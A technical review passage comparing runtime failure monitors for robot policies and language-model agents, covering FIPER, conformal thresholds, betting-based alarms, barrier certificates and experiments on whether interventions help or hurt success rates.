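FIPER, described by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, checks for two warning signs at once. To detect unfamiliar observations, it applies random network distillation to the output of the policy's image encoder. The encoder tends to discard details that don't affect the robot's movements, so a change of background is less likely to raise the novelty score than with raw images.

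To measure uncertainty about the next movements, FIPER samples a batch of plans and divides the space around the robot's hand into cells. For each future step, it calculates the share p of plans that fall in each cell and computes the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p. It then adds up the entropies of all the steps. If 16 of 32 plans fall in one cell to the left of an obstacle at a given step and the other 16 fall in one cell to the right, the entropy for that step is 1 bit. If all 32 fall in different cells, it is 5 bits. The variance of the plans measures uncertainty less well, because two tight groups far apart can have a higher variance than a loose scatter.

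FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so a single odd step seldom triggers an alarm and a run doesn't score high just because it is long. The monitor raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step.

Römer and colleagues tested it with 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They also applied Sentinel's consistency score and FAIL-Detect's logpZO to the same recordings, so the results can be compared directly, but they did not include Sentinel's vision-language model. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successful runs with an alarm.

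| Task (test runs) | FIPER | Consistency score | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (400) | 75% / 43% | 9% / 14% | 57% / 23% |
| Stacking blocks (800) | 84% / 38% | 35% / 4% | 48% / 10% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (300) | 98% / 56% | 49% / 7% | 17% / 7% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real, 20) | 100% / 30% | 69% / 36% | 54% / 24% |
| Pushing a chair (real, 20) | 100% / 7% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 17% |
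| Average of the five tasks | 92% / 35% | 52% / 17% | 55% / 16% |

FIPER catches far more failures but also flags about twice as many successful runs. For each method, Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that scored best on these tasks, using a measure that rewards early alarms. This gave FIPER a more sensitive type of threshold than the other two methods.

FIPER's results with a stricter threshold allow a fairer comparison. At that setting it flagged 16% of good runs, similar to the other methods, and still caught 72% of failures, so it does seem better at telling failures from successes. But its alarms came later, on average 47% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 42% for the consistency score and 35% for logpZO. With the sensitive threshold FIPER's alarms came at 30%, so neither setting gave both early warnings and a low false-alarm rate.

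For a policy that fails in 10% of runs, the sensitive threshold would produce about 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones in 1,000 runs. The strict threshold would produce about 72 correct alarms and 144 false ones. Römer and colleagues suggest that early alarms may justify the extra false ones in surgery, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced object may matter less than the time people spend checking alarms.

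The comparison also casts doubt on some of the consistency score's earlier results. On the T-shaped block, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer and colleagues used the same recordings but replaced the running total with a sliding window, and got 71%. They found that running totals work much better on tasks where failed runs last longer than successful ones, because a longer run has more scores to add up. Some of the original accuracy probably came from the length of the runs, as it did for the monitor that counted an agent's tokens.

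Rates from the original papers can't be compared in the same way. FIPER's own false-alarm rate ranges from 7% to 56% depending on the task, so a difference in rates between two monitors tested on different tasks may come mostly from the tasks.

### Requiring one alarm or two

Suppose two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, each catch 80% of failures, and make their errors independently. A monitor that raises an alarm when either detector fires flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of good runs and catches 1 − 0.2² = 96% of failures. A monitor that raises an alarm only when both fire flags 0.05² = 0.25% of good runs and catches 0.8² = 64% of failures.

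Overlapping errors weaken both effects. If the two detectors always raised false alarms on the same runs, the "either" rule and the "both" rule would each flag 5% of good runs. If their false alarms never overlapped, the "either" rule would flag 10% and the "both" rule none.

Sentinel uses the "either" rule, and its detectors' false alarms overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. On the box lids, their separate false alarm rates of 6% and 9% would combine to 14.5% if they were independent, and the measured rate was 13%. Whether the extra alarms are worthwhile depends on how the policy fails. On the lids, adding the vision-language model to the consistency score raised detection by one percentage point and false alarms by seven. In the cloth task, it raised detection from 12% to 88% and false alarms by four points. Developers who don't know how their policy will fail have good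 reason to use both detectors, though the one they turn out not to need will still add false alarms.

FIPER uses the "both" rule. In a separate test of the two rules with FIPER's sensitive thresholds, this rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of good runs. Switching to the "either" rule caught every failure but flagged 95% of good runs, which makes the monitor nearly useless unless false alarms do almost no harm.

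The benefit over a single detector is less certain. A detector that used only uncertainty about the next movements caught 92% of failures and flagged 44% of successful runs. Requiring an unfamiliar observation as well lowered the false-alarm rate to 35% without lowering detection. Nearly all of this improvement came from the rope and chair tasks, which together had only around 20 successful test runs. On the three simulated tasks, the false-alarm rate fell by just one to three percentage points. Unfamiliar scenes probably make the policy's plans less certain, so the two conditions often occur together.

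### Harmless novelty and confident failure

These monitors typically raise false alarms in situations that are new but harmless. Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that measure how far an observation is from those in successful runs. On boxes of familiar size, the detectors flagged 2–5% of the runs in which the robot closed the lids. On boxes of unfamiliar size, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but the detectors flagged every run, whether it succeeded or failed.

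On the same unfamiliar boxes, the consistency score flagged 7% of successful runs. Checking the policy's planned actions can therefore avoid many of the false alarms that come from checking only its observations. But FIPER's uncertainty score, which is computed only from planned actions, still flagged 44% of successful runs across its five tasks.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem with real towels. When they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, most methods became less accurate with thresholds based on familiar runs, and some flagged every run. Thresholds based on successful runs in the altered scene worked better, but developers would have to collect such runs for each new setting. Xu and colleagues argue that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That is reasonable if jerky movements could damage something, but if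 all that matters is a folded towel, the monitor would be stopping successful runs unnecessarily.

Developers face the same choice when deciding which runs the monitor should treat as normal. Agia and colleagues manually removed successful runs in which the robot behaved unacceptably, for example by jittering. They also found that thresholds based on human demonstrations caused many more false alarms than thresholds based on the policy's own successful runs. Retraining a policy may therefore mean collecting new successful runs for its monitor.

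A run can also be unfamiliar just because of its timing. A moving threshold compares step 50 of the current run with step 50 of earlier ones. If the robot starts more slowly or does parts of the task in a different order, its score may be high for that step even though the run is going well. Römer and colleagues give this as a reason moving thresholds raise more false alarms than constant ones when a policy copes with new situations.

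These monitors typically miss failures in which the robot moves confidently and nothing looks unusual. In the cloth task, the policy tends to let go of the cloth before reaching the box, but its successive plans agree, so the consistency score missed 88% of failures. In the T-shaped block task, the policy often leaves the block on the target at the wrong angle. The logpZO score caught only 17% of failures there, perhaps because a block that is nearly in place looks much like one from a successful run. FIPER's "both" rule also misses confident mistakes in strange scenes, because they raise only one of its two scores.

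Sentinel's vision-language model is the only one of these detectors that receives a description of the goal. It can recognise a failure in which the robot moves smoothly, but in the cloth task its alarms came about a second before the time limit.

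## Mathematical guarantees on the false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate measured on recorded runs is only an estimate of the rate on new runs. Some methods choose the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm on a new run stays below a set limit. The proof works for any failure score, good or bad, but it relies on assumptions about the runs that may not hold in practice.

### A threshold from 19 successful runs

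*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a surgical robot that had learned four tasks from human demonstrations. The robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube) on real hardware. The monitor uses a world model, a network trained on the demonstrations to predict how the camera image normally changes when the robot makes a given movement. The failure score is high when the image a few steps later is far from the predicted one.

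For each task, Huang and colleagues collected 19 successful runs of the policy, recorded the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the largest of these 19 peaks. A single crossing sets off the alarm, so a new successful run causes a false alarm only if its peak is higher than all 19.

If nothing sets the new run apart from the other 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance that the new run has it is 1 in 20, or slightly less if scores can tie. This is conformal prediction in its simplest form. The argument covers the whole run rather than a single step, and it holds even if the world model is poor.

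For N successful runs and a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the general rule is to sort the peaks from lowest to highest and take the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 19 and α = 0.05 this gives position 19, the largest peak. Fewer runs can't support a 5% limit. The ten successful runs in the chair test, for example, could support a limit of 1 in 11 at best, or about 9%, and a 1% limit takes at least 99 runs.

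Using the wrist camera, the surgical monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 80 successful test runs (2.5%) and caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%). These results are from one of four random starting points from which Huang and colleagues trained the monitor. Across all four, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and the detection rate averaged 93.4%. The 2.5% was probably partly luck, since the average is close to the 5% that the theory predicts.

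### Exchangeable runs

The assumption that nothing sets the new run apart is called exchangeability. Runs are exchangeable if they were equally likely to occur in any order, which is true of independent runs under the same conditions. The assumption stops being true if the lighting changes, a tool wears out or developers retrain the policy. It also fails if someone picks the tidiest runs for calibration, since new runs will then tend to score higher than the selected ones.

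Developers already have human demonstrations that they could use as calibration runs, but the 1-in-20 argument wouldn't apply, because the new runs come from the policy. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's successful runs had median peak scores 2.2% to 8.4% lower than the demonstrations, and their scores varied less. A threshold based on demonstrations would probably have been too high for this policy, and the monitor would have missed more failures. For Agia and colleagues' consistency score, the threshold from demonstrations was too low instead.

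The calibration runs must also be kept out of the monitor's training data. A network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold based on their scores would be too low. Huang and colleagues therefore trained on demonstrations and calibrated on separate runs, which avoids this problem but sets aside successful runs that could have improved the monitor.

### Thresholds that change during a run

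With a moving threshold like FAIL-Detect's, setting a separate 5% threshold for each step would not keep the false-alarm limit valid for the whole run, because a long run gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

The solution is to settle the shape of the threshold in advance and calibrate a single number. Let m(t) be the typical score at step t and w(t) its typical spread, both estimated from separate runs. For each calibration run, the developer finds the largest value, over all steps, of

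(score(t) − m(t)) / w(t).

If c is the largest of the 19 results, the threshold m(t) + c·w(t) also limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run to 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies, with the adjusted peak in place of the raw one.

Moving thresholds gave mixed results on the surgical tasks. With the wrist camera, switching from a constant threshold to a moving one reduced false alarms from 2 in 80 to none, but detection also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested a score based on the uncertainty in the policy's planned movements, similar to one of FIPER's. With a constant threshold, this score raised no false alarms and caught 29.4% of failures. With a moving one, it flagged 14 of 80 successful runs and caught only 10% of failures. That false-alarm rate, 17.5%, is high for a 5% limit. It may be due to chance, since they tried moving thresholds on 14 combinations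 of score and camera, and a threshold set from 19 runs can easily be a poor one.

### What an average limit hides

The 1-in-20 chance is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developers might have collected. Once they have a particular set, the threshold is fixed, and its true false-alarm rate may be well above or below 5%.

For continuous scores and independent runs, the spread is easy to work out. The true rate exceeds x only if all 19 calibration peaks happen to miss the top share x of good runs. Each peak misses it with a probability of 1 − x, so

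P(true false-alarm rate > x) = (1 − x)^19.

For x = 10%, this is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%, so roughly one in seven developers who follow the recipe correctly will end up with a monitor that interrupts more than 10% of good runs. The chance of a true rate above 5% is about 38%, and the chance of one above 20% is 1.4%. If a developer calibrates four tasks separately, as in the surgical study, the chance that at least one of them has a true rate above 10% is about 44%.

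Collecting more runs reduces this risk. If a developer sets the threshold at the largest of 59 peaks, they can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%, although the higher threshold will miss more failures. With 999 runs and the threshold at the 950th peak, the true rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. Few robotics teams have that many successful runs of one task, but the developer of a widely used software agent might.

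The limit also applies only to the average across different kinds of run. Suppose 90% of successful runs are routine and the monitor flags 1% of them, while the other 10% are unusual and it flags 41%. The overall rate is 5%, so the monitor meets a 5% limit even though it flags unusual runs far more often. Calibrating each group separately solves this only if someone has identified the groups and collected enough successful runs of each.

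Even when the limit holds, it allows 50 false alarms in every 1,000 successful runs. A developer could keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5% by setting the limit for each run at 0.05%, but computing a conformal threshold would then require at least 1,999 successful runs.

### Betting against a good run

A threshold on the peak score depends only on the worst moment of a run. Software agents in trouble often show many weak signs instead, such as failed commands and repeated searches, that also occur in good runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method called testing by betting to accumulate these signs.

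At each step, their monitor checks yes/no conditions, such as whether the latest command failed or whether the agent has tried the same action before. A rule fires if all its conditions hold, and the monitor fires if any rule does. Each time the monitor fires, it adds to the evidence that the run needs an intervention, but a firing is not itself an alarm.

The method treats this evidence as the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every step that the monitor will fire. The odds are fair for a reference rate p, which is meant to be the highest rate at which the monitor fires in good runs. Each step multiplies the gambler's money by

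exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when the money reaches 1/α.

With a reference rate of 0.2 and a λ for which exp(λ) = 3, the denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A step on which the monitor fires therefore multiplies the money by 3/1.4, or about 2.14, and a silent step multiplies it by 1/1.4, or about 0.71. For α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 20. Four firings in a row are enough, because 2.14⁴ is about 21. If a silent step follows the third firing, the money drops to about 7, and two more firings are needed to pass 20.

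In a good run where the monitor fires at exactly the reference rate, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.14 + 0.8 × 0.71 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and stops on reaching 20 can succeed at most one time in 20, since otherwise they would finish with more than 1 on average. This result, known as Ville's inequality, also holds when the odds are worse than fair, as they are when the monitor fires less often.

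The limit covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks the total. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every step, would add a new chance of a false alarm each time. The betting argument also doesn't require the steps to be independent, which matters because an agent's mistakes tend to come in clusters. It does require the reference rate to be a true upper limit for good runs.

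### Stopping a coding agent early

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, with a coding agent based on the small language model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 recorded runs to learn the rules and 120 to test them. A language model generated conditions, which the researchers expanded to 5,356, and a search algorithm combined ten of them into seven rules. One rule fires if the agent has repeated a failed action at least eight times in the last 50 steps.

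The chosen monitor fires most of the time, even in good runs, so the reference rate was 0.78. At the stake used, each firing raises the evidence by only about 6.5%, and each silent step lowers it by about 23%. From step 50 onwards, the monitor can stop a run once the evidence reaches 100. If the monitor fires at every step, the evidence reaches 100 after 73 steps.

On the 120 test runs, the results were as follows.

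| | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 (29.59%) |
| Successful runs stopped | 0 of 22 | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Tasks solved | 22 | 19 |
| Share of completed runs that succeed | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

An alarm level of 100 corresponds to α = 1%, but that 1% covers only false alarms that arise by chance in runs that fire no more often than the reference rate. Chen and colleagues also allowed 10% of good runs to exceed that rate, and the betting argument does not limit false alarms in those runs. If the reference rate is right for the other 90%, the overall limit is the sum of the two, 11%. The measured rate of 13.64% is slightly higher, but three false alarms in 22 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the limit.

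The 11% figure also assumes that the reference rate is correct, but Chen and colleagues estimated that rate from the same runs they used to choose the rules. They prove a separate limit for this situation, which holds if swapping some training runs for others changes the monitor's behaviour only slightly. With 34 successful training runs, their simplified formula gives a limit of at least 36% at 95% confidence, even if the swaps make no difference. The monitor stopped only 1 of those 34 runs.

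The agent solved 19 tasks with the monitor and 22 without it. The success rate still rose from 18.33% to 21.59% because the monitor removed more failures than successes from the count. The stronger argument for the monitor is that it saves tokens. The agent used about two thirds as many tokens with it, or roughly 24% fewer per solved task. That trade suits someone who pays for thousands of runs and can tolerate some losses, but not someone who needs a particular bug fixed.

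More careful betting would not have avoided the false alarms, as two of the stopped runs show. In one, the agent kept trying to edit text that it could not find in the file, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the faulty permission setting and was searching the documentation, and the run would have succeeded. The monitor fired at every step of both runs, so their evidence was identical and both stopped at step 73. Anyone can read the monitor's rules, but some are hard to justify as warning signs. One of the rules behind the false alarm fires when the agent has hardly repeated itself in its first 50 steps.

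### Barrier certificates

Betting can also test whether an existing safety argument still holds. One such argument uses a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of a system, such as the position and speed of a robot arm. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

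If all three conditions hold, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. The argument is the same as for the gambler. If B starts at 0.05 and doesn't rise on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 1.

Engineers can prove the third condition for simple systems with known physics. For complex ones, they train a neural network to act as B, and the condition may fail in places that the training data didn't cover or after conditions change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore bet against the certificate while the system runs. Each step multiplies the evidence by

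1 + λ·(new value of B − old value of B),

so the evidence grows when B rises. The stake λ may change from step to step but can depend only on what has already happened. In their version it drops to zero when B has recently been falling, so that the gambler doesn't lose money during quiet periods. If the certificate is valid, the evidence reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. This needs no calibration runs and no exchangeability.

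Cao and colleagues set α at 5% and tested 1,000 starting points on a simple simulated system whose certificate was known to be valid. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any one starting point.

The limit applies to false alarms defined as those raised while the certificate is valid, but a developer usually cares about alarms on runs that would have ended well. In another simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid but never pushed the system into an unsafe state. The monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of runs. These alarms were correct by this definition, but every intervention they triggered would have been unnecessary for safety.

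### A protective stop on a robot policy

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on the vision-language-action model π0.5, which performed three simulated household tasks. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot arm left a box-shaped workspace. In 180 runs they introduced faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped moving and locked its brakes.

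The test included three alarm levels. The constant level stays at 1/α, which was 10. The patient level starts about 55 times higher and falls to 10 by the end of the run, so early alarms need very strong evidence. The early-alarm level starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, so it detects trouble sooner, but it also raises the limit on the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27%.

| Alarm level | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
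|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | – | 83 of 180 | 12 |
| Early-alarm | about 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Patient | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

At the early-alarm level, which Cao and colleagues chose for their main test, the stop prevented 64 of 83 exits from the workspace and lost two completed tasks. That is a good result if leaving the workspace could injure someone. At least 54 of the 137 alarms were unnecessary for safety, because they came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. Those stops did little harm only because the faults had already ruined most of those runs.

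The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults, 26 of which completed the task. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The mathematical limit may not apply to these runs, because it holds only if the certificate is valid. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on only 20 fault-free runs for each task and did not prove it valid. The certificate also uses 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

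Stopping the arm did not help complete the tasks, so Cao and colleagues used recorded movements to correct the policy's commands for each fault. With these corrections, the policy completed 101 of the 180 runs, and the arm left the workspace once.

### Misses, changed conditions and the value of intervening

A monitor can satisfy a limit on false alarms without being useful. For example, one that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet a 5% limit. Huang and colleagues tested a score that measures how uncertain the world model is about the next image. Calibrated on the same 19 runs per task and used with the wrist camera, it raised no false alarms but caught only 4.1% of failures, compared with 95.6% for their own score.

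Developers can also derive a limit on misses, but only by making assumptions about failures. If they calibrate on failed runs, for instance, the limit holds only for new failures that resemble the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on misses for their betting method, but in the coding test they let the search ignore up to 60% of failures when choosing the rules, and the monitor missed about 70% of failures. A betting monitor can also miss fast failures, because evidence takes time to build up. In some of the robot runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

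The limit on false alarms can fail when conditions change. Huang and colleagues note that calibrating for real tissue would require new successful runs, and that their demonstrations came from a single operator. It is hard to predict how far the false-alarm rate will miss its target after such a change. In one experiment with replayed runs, the target was 5% and the actual rate was 26.5%. A monitor that tests a barrier certificate does not need calibration runs similar to those it will monitor, but it raises alarms when conditions change, whether or not the change is dangerous.

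None of these limits accounts for what happens after the alarm. The surgical monitor has no recovery procedure, and Chen and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on the application. When failures are rare, a monitor that just meets a 5% limit can raise more false alarms than there are failures to catch. If each false alarm made an otherwise successful run fail, such a monitor would cause more failures than it prevented, even if it rescued every failing run.

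## Experiments that run the same tasks with and without intervention

To measure the effect of intervening, researchers run an agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor that can intervene, then compare the outcomes. Intervening lowered the agent's success rate by 26 points in one experiment and raised it by 21 points in another.

### Recoveries against disruptions

A recovery is a run that fails without intervention and succeeds with it. A disruption is a run that succeeds without intervention and fails with it. Let p be the failure prevalence, r the share of failing runs that recover, and d the share of succeeding runs that the intervention disrupts. Then

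change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The change is positive if p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d).

If intervening saves 20% of the runs that would otherwise fail but spoils 10% of those that would succeed, it raises the overall success rate only when more than a third of runs would fail without it.

Both rates depend on when the monitor raises an alarm and what the intervention then does. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and the intervention rescues a fifth of those, so r is 18%. If the monitor also flags 5% of good runs and the intervention spoils half of those, d is 2.5% and the threshold is about 12%. Either a better detector or an intervention that spoils fewer good runs can lower this threshold.

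### A critic that scored well and lowered success

In early 2026, researchers used this formula to explain why a critic that scored well in offline tests, with an AUROC of 0.94, made agents perform worse. The critic is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that estimates the chance that an agent's latest action will lead to failure. When the estimate exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the action or added a warning prompting the agent to reconsider.

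The researchers tested three agents, built on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several articles; 30 research questions from GAIA, which require tools; and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They ran each task three times. The table gives success rates after they calibrated the critic's estimates for each agent.

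| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Undo | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7% | 15.0% | – |

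Without calibration, undoing actions left GLM's success rate on HotPotQA unchanged. Uncalibrated warnings to Qwen produced the largest gain on ALFWorld, 2.8 points, or about 17 extra successes in 606 runs. The researchers report a p-value of 0.014 for this gain, but they tested four versions of the intervention. If the p-value is uncorrected, as those in their tables are, correcting for the four versions raises it to about 0.056. The gain is therefore much less certain than MiniMax's losses. The smaller losses on GAIA are also uncertain because they come from only 30 tasks.

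### Why MiniMax lost so much

Most of MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA came from runs that never produced an answer. The share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one example, a Qwen agent was asked which actor from the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and identified the answer immediately. The critic intervened, so the agent started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. After 18 steps the agent had used up its allowance without answering. MiniMax got stuck in such loops far more often than Qwen.

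The researchers attribute part of the difference between agents to calibration. They divided the critic's raw score, the log-odds of failure, by a number T fitted for each agent. For GLM, T was 8.81, so the critic's original estimate had to exceed about 0.97 before the adjusted estimate passed 0.6. This cut interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax, T was 1.05, which changed almost nothing, and it still received 2.71 interventions per task.

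But most of the gap can't be due to the number of interventions. Before calibration, GLM received nearly as many interventions as MiniMax but lost only 0 to 3 points on HotPotQA. The agents' reactions seem to matter more. The researchers estimate that GLM recovered in 25% of its failing runs and MiniMax in 12%, while interventions disrupted 15% of GLM's good runs and 35% of MiniMax's.

More informative warnings did not reliably help. When the agent itself wrote a short explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen's rate was still lower than without intervention.

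All the disruptions the researchers examined occurred in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps, so they recommend not intervening that early. But on ALFWorld, intervening only later removed the benefit. Qwen succeeded in 5.8% of runs without intervention, 5.8% with late warnings and 4.3% with late undoing. Waiting a minimum number of steps before intervening protects agents that often answer correctly at once, but it can also block useful early interventions.

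### What a better critic could gain

A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, did no better in offline tests, where its best AUROC was 0.927. The researchers also estimated how well a perfect critic would do by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotPotQA, success would rise from 57.0% to 64.7% for Qwen, from 70.3% to 75.0% for GLM and from 64.0% to 68.0% for MiniMax. Even with no false interventions, undoing actions would therefore rescue only about a ninth to a fifth of failures.

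Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would give higher success rates, of 68%, 77% and 75%. These figures imply that a fresh attempt succeeds on 23% to 31% of tasks that failed the first time. But this approach requires a way to recognise the better result, and a language model that compared only the final answers was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Chance variation between attempts also affects the recovery and disruption rates. Some failing runs would succeed if the agent tried again, and some successful ones would fail. A comparison of two separate attempts counts these changes as recoveries and disruptions even if the intervention had no influence. Restarting both versions from the same state, or adding a control group that is rerun without intervention, can help separate chance from the effect of the intervention.

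The researchers conclude that the harm comes mainly from interrupting the agent rather than from poor predictions. On HotPotQA, Qwen did worse than its 57% baseline at every threshold they tried between 0.4 and 0.9. With interventions at random moments, but as often as the critic's, Qwen scored 49%, close to its 51% with the critic at its standard threshold.

The reported counts suggest that the alarms were poor too, despite the critic's high AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, the system intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. Qwen had solved 58 of the 100 without intervention, so the system must have interrupted at least 36 of those 58, or 62%. With intervention, 7 tasks that Qwen had failed were solved and only 11 of the 58 failed, so most false interventions in this set wasted effort without ruining the result.

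### The 50-task pilot test

The researchers propose a test before deployment. A developer runs about 50 tasks with and without intervention, estimates p, r and d, and turns the intervention on only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin. In their ALFWorld pilot, p was 89.3%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, and the predicted gain was

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 4.7 points.

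The full test also showed gains, but they were smaller, at 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. Both came from the calibrated undo intervention, which the guidelines use for the pilot.

On the pilot tasks, the formula only restates the difference between the two success rates. To use it as a prediction, the developer must assume that new tasks will behave similarly. If the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks three times, the percentages correspond to 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 pairs of runs. If each of those 25 changes had been equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. The disruption rate is also based on only 16 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

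A 50-task pilot is better at detecting large losses than small gains. A 26-point loss means 13 fewer successes, which is hard to miss, whereas a 2.8-point gain means one or two more.

Pilot results for one type of task may not apply to another. The recovery and disruption rates for the three agents pool HotPotQA and GAIA, and for GLM they imply that intervention should help when the failure rate is above 37.5%. GLM failed 65.6% of GAIA runs, so the formula predicts a gain of about 11 points, but undoing actions lowered its success rate by 6.6 points. For Qwen, the pooled rates predict a gain of about 10 points on GAIA, but its success rate fell by 6.7 points. The pooled rates may be unreliable, because the run counts behind them don't match the agents' reported success rates. In any case, the GAIA results show that a high failure rate is not enough to make intervention worthwhile.

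A much larger experiment gives some support to small pilots. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 0.9 million runs that changed one part of an agent system at a time. A pilot of 20 labelled tasks per benchmark was enough to decide where to switch to a stronger model. Switching on that basis scored 57.4 on average, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less. The same pilot didn't help decide whether to give the agent feedback on its errors, because always giving feedback worked just as well.

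### Rolling back runs that fail a check

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) raised an agent's success rate from 52% to 73% by rolling back flagged runs. The paper also describes a lightweight monitor that catches about 71% of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5%. The two results come from different tests and different kinds of alarm, so this monitor did not trigger the rollbacks.

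The monitor reads telemetry, such as the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, the tools it called and any errors. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's signals, then adds up its prediction errors with a rule much like the one for W in the desktop-agent monitor. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds. The 71% comes from a simulator that generates these signals directly, without a language model, so the failures have the signatures built into the simulator. In a comparison with simple checks on real runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 good runs (17%).

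The monitor also depended heavily on the language model it was calibrated on. When applied to a different model, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

The checks triggered the rollbacks instead. One check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures in the comparison and flagged none of the 63 good runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs, where they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 good runs. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

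When a check failed, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there. The repair test covered 55 wrong runs, with three repeats of each version.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
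| The finding, with the values involved | 36% |
| The finding and an instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row is the control for chance variation that the critic experiment lacked. Simply getting another attempt accounts for about a third of the recoveries in the best version. Only that version's advantage over the control remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tested. Adding the values did not seem to help, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total.

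Across all 120 runs, the best version recovered 25 failures. It spoiled none of the good runs because the checks never flagged one, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a rollback does to a run that was going well.

Dubey also tried repairs after telemetry alarms, in 25 live runs with deliberately introduced faults. Retrying fixed four of the five cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the cases with other types of fault. If a tool was broken, for example, the agent got the same bad result again. Runs in which the agent was stuck in a loop did end sooner, after 10 steps instead of 30.

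### Reasons for the opposite results

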